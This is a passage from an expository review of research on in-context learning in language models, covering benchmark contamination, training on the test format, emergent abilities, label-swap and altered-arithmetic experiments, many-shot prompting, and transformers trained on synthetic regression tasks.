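Li and Flanigan tested whether newer datasets are harder. They removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, and found that models fine-tuned on the remaining ones did equally well on old and new datasets. A bigger problem is that few datasets are newer than a recent model's training data. The uncontaminated pairings of model and dataset therefore tend to involve older, weaker models, which might have failed anyway.

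The direct evidence is also noisy. Li and Flanigan searched the data used to fine-tune Vicuna and Alpaca, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. They found 33 examples of RTE in Vicuna's data, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples in its data.

If a task leaked into a model's training data, a high score is weaker evidence that the model learned the task from a few examples. Li and Flanigan's result is a good reason to distrust such claims about the models they tested. The leak matters less when the score is used to show how many tasks a model can do, since training is how the model acquires its skills. GPT-3's ability to translate French, for example, still counts as a skill even though it learned French in pretraining.

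### Training aimed at the kind of test

Developers can also deliberately raise a score without leaking test data. They can add many other questions in the benchmark's format, such as four-option multiple choice, to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and try to measure its effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

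"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With equal pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

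On MMLU, the newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more. Their lead also disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options and instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers as continuations of the question. Two other benchmarks normally use this method, and the newer models led on them only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. After the extra training, the improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computation was about a sixth of its apparent size.

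The newer models' lead still has some value, since a model that handles a format without extra training is more convenient to use, but it is poor evidence that they would do better on an unrelated task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving all models the same training before comparing them on any benchmark, because benchmarks intended to test similar skills otherwise rank the same models differently.

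Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to models trained to reason. Suitable training data is often hard to find, so they used reinforcement learning in two stages. First they trained each model on one solved problem. Then they had it attempt each benchmark question many times without the answer, and rewarded attempts that matched its most frequent answer. The model gets no outside information about which answers are right beyond the one solved problem, so this training can teach it little new mathematics.

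In the published results, fine-tuned versions of a mathematical base model with 7 billion weights scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel put all the models through the two stages, the gap nearly disappeared. However, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so training after pretraining can add more than familiarity with a test. The results suggest that a large rise in score during reinforcement learning can come partly from getting used to the task, though this may not hold for the largest reasoning models, since these models were small and specialised in mathematics. Unfamiliarity with a task can also hide ability. On a test of clinical diagnosis, base models that had scored poorly reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same procedure.

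### Sudden jumps

Measurement is also central to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In the paper's typical graph, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply.

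Google's PaLM beat chance on the word-sense test WiC with 540 billion parameters, after a 62-billion-parameter version had not. It used the same left-to-right design that Brown and colleagues had suspected of holding GPT-3 back. If many abilities appear this way, a model's failures today are a poor guide to what a larger one will do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps mostly come from the scoring rule. Suppose that prediction error per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, following a curve of the form (N/c)^α, where α is negative. The probability p of getting a single token right then rises smoothly too. But if an answer has L tokens and the rule gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly

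$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}=\left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}.$$

With a ten-token answer, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. When it rises from 0.50 to 0.80, twice as large an improvement, the score rises by only about 0.1. On a test of 100 questions, a model at 0.50 would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability. The last column falls steadily throughout.

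Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they still required wholly correct answers but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they concede is untrue, since an early mistake in a calculation can spoil what follows.

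Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want strict scoring. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and being close does not make 37 more useful. The same holds for a program that has to run. The rise from 0.11 to 0.60 is therefore a real change for a user, from a system that usually fails to one that usually succeeds, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

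Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's strict score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Changing the measure also did not remove every jump. The prediction error still bent sharply on a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci conclude that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. The jump on MMLU remained sharp when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability a model assigns to each answer. Extra training on multiple-choice questions had more effect. Without it, the older models began to beat guessing at around 10^22 arithmetic operations of pretraining. After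 training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at around 6 × 10^20, about 17 times less, and accuracy then rose by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computation. Much of the jump on MMLU therefore seems to reflect models becoming able to handle the multiple-choice format without extra training.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes models that still perform at chance on a task, and uses how they respond to estimate when larger models will be able to do the task from a few examples. The method can predict a jump in performance only on tasks that someone has already thought to test and has training data for.

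## Experiments that change the examples or the rules

When a prompt contains correct examples of a familiar task, a model can answer correctly either by recognising the task or by learning it from the examples, so its answers don't show which it did. From 2022 onwards, researchers altered prompts to distinguish between the two. If the model uses the examples only to identify the task, wrong answers in them should barely reduce its accuracy. A positive film review labelled "negative", for instance, still shows that the task is to sort reviews by sentiment. But if the model works out its rule from the examples, it should follow whatever rule they show, even a false one.

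### Wrong and meaningless labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answers in few-shot prompts with random ones from the same set of options. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt, and tested six models, the smallest with 774 million weights and the largest GPT-3. Random answers lowered scores by at most five points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

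When there are two options, a random label is still right half the time, so Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks. It lost nearly 10 points on classification, but still did better than with no examples. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences typically lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring. The examples seemed mainly to show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. Eight examples were enough for this, and more hardly helped.

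However, a model that ignores random labels might still be able to learn from consistent ones. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the best a model can do is fall back on what it already knows about sentiment. A stricter test gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts that knowledge.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a team mostly from Google swapped every label in the examples, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive", but marked the model's answers by the true labels. A model that usually scored 90% would stay there if it ignored the swap and fall to 10% if it learned the swap perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, went from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the way to a complete reversal. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models barely changed their answers, and GPT-3 itself fell only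 to the level of guessing.

The Google team also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could use them correctly only by learning their meanings from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On the inference test RTE, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

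*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used both kinds of change to measure recognition and learning separately. With random labels, a model can use only recognition. With arbitrary numbers as labels and no instruction, it has to learn. On 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels was about the same for every model size and number of examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones.

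These results are compatible. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion weights, and Pan and colleagues found little besides recognition in small models. The GPT-3 results also fit together if attaching a new label to a category is easier than overriding a label that already has a meaning. Larger models are better at both, but prior knowledge still affects their answers. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit.

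Further training can also change the balance. The Google team found that fine-tuning PaLM on instructions made it better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following swapped ones. With swapped labels, the tuned models' accuracy never fell clearly below chance. This may suit users, since someone who labels good reviews "negative" is more likely to have made a mistake than to have meant it. But it also makes a tuned model's failure to follow swapped labels weak evidence that it cannot learn. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete even during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more strongly were worse at in-context learning.

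Learning that "foo" means "negative" is also a very small feat, because once a model has noticed that the reviews differ in sentiment, there are only two ways to assign the labels. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might match the examples to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. This objection applies less to the Google team's hardest test, in which the inputs were lists of numbers and the label depended on which side of a hidden boundary each list fell. No familiar concept corresponds to that boundary, but sufficiently large models could still do the task.

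### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Classification tasks rarely require a new procedure. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well on and changed a rule in each, but not the method of solution. A model should do about as well under the new rule if it has learned a general method, but worse if it has learned a procedure that only fits the usual conditions.

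Their clearest case is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 25 and 36, a person adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 62, where ordinary addition gives 61. GPT-4, told to think step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, because it was right 90% of the time when the researchers asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, which tests whether it knows when to carry.

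GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that accuracy depends partly on how often a kind of sum appears in the training text. The gap between base 10 and base 9 was wider for longer numbers. On four-digit sums, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. It placed objects correctly from compass directions 98% of the time, but only 9% after the researchers turned the compass 180 degrees. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

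Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician who has to name a note in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual one. People might also do worse under the new rules. Wu and colleagues expect people would manage given enough time, but they did not test anyone. They also found that models that scored higher on the ordinary tasks mostly scored higher on the altered ones, so ordinary benchmarks still provide some information about the more general skill.

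The altered sums also allow the comparison that was missing from the dispute over GPT-3's arithmetic, in which nostalgebraist asked what a fiftieth example of addition could show that the first 49 had not. The researchers gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of two-digit addition in each base. The table shows the percentage of sums it then got right.

| Base | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
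| 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 88.7 |

In base 10, the examples could add almost nothing to GPT-4's accuracy. In base 8, one example was nearly enough, which suggests that GPT-4 recognised a method it already had. In base 9, accuracy was still rising at sixteen examples, which together removed about four fifths of the errors. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gains were levelling off before accuracy reached the base 10 level. The table is still good evidence that GPT-4 used the examples for more than identifying the task, since the prompt had already stated the base. Some of the gain probably came from the worked steps, which gave GPT-4 a reliable way to set out a calculation it could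 already partly do.

*MatheMagic* (2025) comes closer to the fake arithmetic that nostalgebraist had in mind. It changes a rule of arithmetic and leaves the model to infer the change from solved examples. About a fifth of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, so a model that ignores the change gets those right by accident. With those questions excluded, Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0% with no examples and 44.1% with 512, still getting more than half of the questions wrong. A model cannot guess an unstated rule, so essentially all of the improvement came from the prompt.

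### Reasoning models and stated rules

None of these models was trained to reason at length, and such training makes a changed rule easier to handle. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes answers that small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 gave to Wu and colleagues' addition prompt. Asked for 66 plus 50 in base 7, one model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the total back to 146 in base 7. Another adds the digits directly in base 7. The first method needs no practice in base-7 addition. A few sample answers do not establish a success rate, but two-digit sums in an unusual base are probably no longer a hard test for the leading systems.

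*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) suggests that reasoning training has helped models a great deal with applying a rule that the prompt states, and less with inferring one from evidence. In its easier task, which resembles Wu and colleagues' tests, a model has to work out what a program would do after a stated change. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at this. In the harder task, the model must first use the result of the original run to infer something hidden about that run. The same two models solved fewer than half of these problems. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 10% on the harder problems that contained a certain kind of loop, but could score over 70% on the easier equivalents.

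Models can struggle to apply a rule many times in a row even when it is stated. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gives models a complete procedure for addition and has them write out every step. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B got 39% of 35-digit sums right using the procedure, compared with 26% when it answered directly and 14% with ordinary step-by-step working. Its accuracy still declined as the numbers got longer, and the other models nearly always did worse with the procedure than without it. These failures come from unreliable execution rather than from learning, and in practice letting the model run a program would avoid them.

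### Hundreds of examples and a grammar book

GPT-3 accepted only short prompts, which limited how much anyone could teach it with examples, but later models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains over few-shot prompting on many tasks. With enough examples, the model learned to follow swapped labels, which it had failed to do with only a few, and it learned functions of long lists of numbers. This extends the trend that Pan and colleagues had seen up to 32 examples. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues also found that long lists of problems without their solutions could be quite effective on complex reasoning tasks. Such lists cannot teach a method directly, so part of the many-shot gain also comes from recognition.

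Translation is a more natural test if the language is missing from the training text. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests models on Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received a linguist's reference materials, including a grammar of several hundred pages. On chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation in short runs of characters, the best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

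Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the improvement came from the sentences. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model on them also worked about as well as giving a language model the whole book. These results undermine the claim, which observers had readily accepted, that the models learned Kalamang by studying its grammatical rules and applying them. The models learned something closer to matching words and phrases than to understanding how the language works. The evidence for task learning still mostly holds, because a model with no prior exposure to a language can only get its words from the prompt.

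Pretraining text is also of little help in controlling a robot. Van der Merwe and Jha (2025), in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, had GPT-4o correct a robot's movements when it missed a target, for example when sliding a puck over a surface of unknown friction. The prompt listed 20 earlier attempts as bare numbers, giving the movement, the size of the miss and the correction that would have fixed it. In the puck task, the robot's final miss was less than half as large as when GPT-4o relied on its existing knowledge. GPT-4o also did better on four of the five tasks, and slightly worse on the other, than a simple statistical method that fitted a straight-line relationship to similar attempts. A language model can therefore extract a numerical pattern from 20 examples about as well as a modest purpose-built method, without being trained for the task.

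de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, asks whether all this meets a formal definition. In the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, a system learns a task if enough examples make it likely to be nearly right. For any tolerated error ε and risk of failure δ, there must be a number of examples after which

$$\Pr[\text{error}\le\varepsilon]\ge 1-\delta.$$

De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits this definition mathematically, but that only experiments can show how good a form of learning it is. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* tests four models on nine families of tasks built from simple formal grammars, with up to 100 examples and 1.89 million predictions per model. As the number of examples grew, accuracy rose steadily, and the differences among models and among prompt styles shrank.

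The definition requires success only on questions from the same source as the examples. De Wynter found that models were sensitive to changes of source, especially with step-by-step prompts, and that their accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks. He concludes that models pick up regularities in the prompt and have a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. A learner that had found the underlying rule would have been less affected by such changes. This result weakens claims of generality more than the random-label experiments do, because the models did learn in these cases.

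### Learning from documents

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a model can use the kind of new information that people meet at work. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), domain experts assembled 500 bodies of material that were invented, altered or too obscure for models to know well, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or a set of experimental data. The experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. A model sees the material in its prompt and solves a task only if its answer meets all of the experts' requirements, about 17 per task. Without the material, the success rate was below 1%, so prior knowledge alone is rarely enough to solve a whole task.

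When given the material, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models scored about six percentage points lower when they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulation than when the material stated the rules. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks on legal and regulatory rules, 31.1% of those on experimental data and 16.8% of those on observational data. More reasoning raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

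Dou and colleagues conclude that models remain remarkably poor at learning from context. One of their cases suggests a milder reading, because the model failed the task despite using part of the context correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from the manual of an invented logistics company, and the user demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini correctly refused because the manual contained no such command, but it failed because its alternative plan left out a compulsory request for airspace clearance.

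Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that models often meet most of a task's requirements but still fail the task. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the requirements in their tests but solved 22.55% of the tasks. If failures were independent, meeting 76% of requirements would give a success rate of about 1% on a task with 17 of them. Among the tasks that failed by a single requirement, three quarters of the missed items concerned local conventions, such as an exact warning phrase or the order of steps, rather than facts. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 list the conventions in the material before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of those in the marking scheme. Having it write the list, answer, and then check and repair the answer raised the success rate to 28.14%.

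GPT-5.1 had therefore taken in much more of the material than 23.7% suggests, but it often failed to use all of it at once. The 76% probably overstates how much it took in, because a sensible answer could meet some requirements without the material. Both figures are dated, since GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025. Its successor, GPT-5.2, did worse in the tests by Dou and colleagues, so the trend is hard to judge.

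Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over a series of related tasks, using 301 tasks in six sequences. The two best of the 12 ranked systems used plain in-context learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a reward of 0.196 this way and 0.132 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.189 with in-context learning and 0.148 with a dedicated memory program. Learning from the prompt is therefore still among the best ways for these systems to improve with experience.

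### How much each explanation can claim

For particular kinds of task, the experiments allow rough estimates of how much few-shot success comes from recognition and how much from learning. No single percentage divides success between the two. On an ordinary prompt, a large model may be able to reach the right answer either way, so the two shares could add up to more than 100%.

Task recognition can account for most of the benefit of examples, often over 90%, when models of GPT-3's generation do familiar classification and multiple-choice tasks, because that much of the benefit remained when every label was wrong. It probably also accounts for most of the benefit in trivia and translation, where GPT-3's answers had to come from its weights. Most of the 2020 benchmark results were therefore evidence of broad ability rather than quick learning.

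Nearly all of the success can be attributed to learning from the prompt on tasks where the prompt supplies a rule or facts that the model could not have guessed, as in *MatheMagic*, Kalamang and CL-bench. Models succeed only partly on these tasks, and they tend to do better when the prompt states the rule or the new task resembles familiar ones. Base-9 addition draws on both prior knowledge and learning, since GPT-4 had some prior knowledge of number bases but needed many examples to add reliably in one it had rarely encountered.

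These estimates depend on assumptions about what the models' training text contained. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so Wu and colleagues could not rule out that it included some of their altered tasks. A model that seems to learn a new rule from 16 examples may have been trained on thousands of similar rules, and experiments that change only the prompt cannot show how many of them it needed.

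## Experiments with models trained on artificial tasks

Researchers have to control a model's training data to find out how many related tasks it needs before it can learn a new one. They cannot do this with internet text, so they train small transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and its successors) from scratch on invented tasks. A program generates all the data, so the researchers know exactly which tasks the model has seen and can add or remove tasks. They can often also calculate the best possible answer and compare it with the model's.

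### Averaging over known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an influential theory of what the examples in a prompt do. The theory starts from the fact that the parts of a document are related. An encyclopedia biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts the text better if it has inferred what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. If a user writes "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" on successive lines, the theory holds that the model continues with "Polish" because the lines fit the biography concept far better than most others, even though few documents look like that.

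In mathematical terms, the model averages over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

The left side is the probability the model gives to an output after reading the prompt. On the right, the first factor is the probability of that output if a particular concept is the correct one, and the second is the probability that this concept is correct, given the prompt. The integral adds up the product over all concepts. Bayes' rule supplies the second factor:

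$$p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\propto p(\text{prompt}\mid\text{concept})\;p(\text{concept}).$$

Here p(concept) is how common the concept was in training, p(prompt | concept) is how well the concept fits the prompt, and ∝ means "is proportional to". As the user adds examples, almost all the probability shifts to one concept. This is a mathematical version of task recognition, and it cannot produce a concept that was missing from training.

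Few-shot prompts differ from ordinary documents because they string together separate examples, so "German" at the end of one might be followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the predictions still become as accurate as possible, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than these unusual transitions obscure. Both the inputs and the answers provide evidence about the concept, which fits the finding that random labels do little harm on familiar tasks.

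They tested the theory on an artificial language with five concepts, each of which determined how likely one symbol was to follow another. The training set had 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Examples did not help a model trained on only one concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. Like GPT-3, the small models were sensitive to the order of the examples and in some settings did better with no examples than with a few. Reordering the examples changed the small models' accuracy by 10 to 40%.

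Researchers disagree about whether large language models average in this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a test based on the fact that, when the order of the data carries no information, any Bayesian learner's forecasts should stay the same on average after it adds its own predictions to the data. Language models failed this test, although *AutoElicit* also cites work from the same year that found in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning. The failure on new concepts is also weak evidence about larger models, because a network can easily memorise five concepts. The next experiments used many more tasks.

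### Two ways to fit a line

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used numerical tasks, each with 20 hidden coefficients. An input is a list of 20 numbers, and its output is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its coefficient. A prompt gives several inputs with their outputs, then one more input, and the model has to predict its output. The model had 9.5 million weights and trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, with no text.

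The best method for this problem is least squares, which finds the coefficients that fit the examples most closely and needs 20 examples to determine them exactly. On new tasks, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. To check whether the model was recalling its training tasks, Garg and colleagues calculated that using the closest of the 32 million sets of coefficients from training would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 sets. It did about as well as the original, although the closest of those sets would give an error of about 0.5, so it must have learned a method for fitting new coefficients. Transformers trained on decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) learned new trees from 100 examples better than the standard tree-fitting algorithms did.

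*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared two solutions that a model could reach in training. Both are easiest to explain with a single coefficient, the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose every training task had slope 1 or slope 3, and the prompt shows the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line of slope 5.

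The memorising solution is the Bayesian average over the training slopes:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_i s_i w_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad s_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i x_j)^2\Big).$$

Each w_i is a training slope, each (x_j, y_j) is an example from the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. The score s_i is higher when slope w_i fits the examples better. Slope 1 misses the two points by 4 and 8, so its squared errors sum to 80. Slope 3 misses them by 2 and 4, so its squared errors sum to 20. With σ² = 1, the scores are e⁻⁴⁰ and e⁻¹⁰, so slope 3 counts about ten trillion times as much as slope 1. The estimate is 3, and further points on the line would increase the relative weight of slope 3.

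The general solution is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. It is the best method when slopes can take any value and follow a bell curve centred on zero. With one coefficient,

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2+\lambda},$$

where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the two points give (5 + 20)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 25/6, or about 4.2. The table adds more points on the same line, then shows what happens when the true slope is 3.

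| Points in the prompt | True slope | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), (2, 10) | 5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| The same and (3, 15) | 5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| The same and (3, 15), (4, 20) | 5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| (1, 3), (2, 6) | 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

If a model is trained only on slopes 1 and 3 and the true slope is 5, ridge regression gets closer to 5 with every data point, while the memorising estimate stays at 3. Memorising is more accurate when the true slope is 3. A model that minimised its training error perfectly would therefore memorise the two training slopes and could never learn slope 5, so it is surprising that training ever produces the general solution, ridge regression.

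### How varied the training must be

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with eight coefficients. They varied the number of different tasks but kept the total number of training sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved like the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression.

The researchers then trained the models on more sequences from the same tasks. This made the models memorise more when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but brought them closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. A task-diversity threshold lies between these numbers. Just above it, the models did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, although they could still have lowered their training error by memorising.

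The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The range of tasks grows much faster, so the models did not need training tasks close to every possible new one. Increasing the size of a small network raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more. Raventós and colleagues conclude that more data is not enough without more variety, which supports a qualified version of Gwern's claim that diverse data forces a model to learn how to learn.

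Ordinary text is not laid out as sets of examples, so some other property of it must encourage in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for such properties using 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, then one more image for the model to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or use those given in the sequence. To test in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters that the model had never seen.

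In-context learning emerged only when the training data was bursty, meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence, and included many characters that were each rare overall. Text also has these properties. The name of a minor figure in a novel may appear 50 times there and almost nowhere else, so learning it from context is more useful than memorizing it. In-context learning also became stronger when a character's label varied between sequences, much as a word's meaning varies with its context.

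The conditions that improved in-context learning initially made the models worse at memorising labels. Models could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the same proportions as words in many languages. The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn in context from the same data. These results help explain how GPT-3 could have acquired in-context learning from plain text, though they concern learning labels, which is much simpler than learning a procedure.

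### New numbers and new kinds of rule

The new tasks used by Raventós and colleagues came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested models on tasks from a region that they had excluded from training. A task with two coefficients can be drawn as an arrow on a compass. In that case, the experiment would be like training a model only on arrows within a certain angle of north, then testing it on arrows that point almost due south. The actual tasks had ten coefficients.

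When the training tasks lay within less than about 120 degrees of "north", the models did well only on tasks in or near that region. When the training tasks extended farther, the models did about equally well in every direction. Noise in the outputs raised the threshold to about 135 degrees, but it stayed near 120 degrees when the network had a different number of layers or the tasks had only three coefficients.

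The untrained region was fairly small. Excluding everything beyond 120 degrees leaves out a quarter of all directions when there are three coefficients, and only about 6% when there are ten. Even so, a Bayesian average over the training region could at best pick the nearest direction inside it, and transformers trained on a region of 45 degrees or more did better.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of training tasks and how widely they were spread across the space of possible tasks. Models trained on too few tasks did badly on all new ones. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region learned new tasks only from that region. Models needed many widely spread training tasks to learn new ones from anywhere in the space. The number of training tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of their diversity.

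Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, identifies a stricter limit by analysing simplified transformers mathematically. A model trained on sufficiently varied tasks can learn new combinations of the directions in those tasks, but nothing that involves other directions. For example, if there are three inputs but the training outputs depend only on the first two, the model can learn new rules that use those two inputs but not a rule that uses the third.

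All of these tasks follow the same kind of rule with different numbers. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained models on mixtures of different kinds of rule. One mixture combined rules that used all 20 inputs with rules that used only two. The model identified from the prompt which kind applied, and did nearly as well as a model trained on that kind alone.

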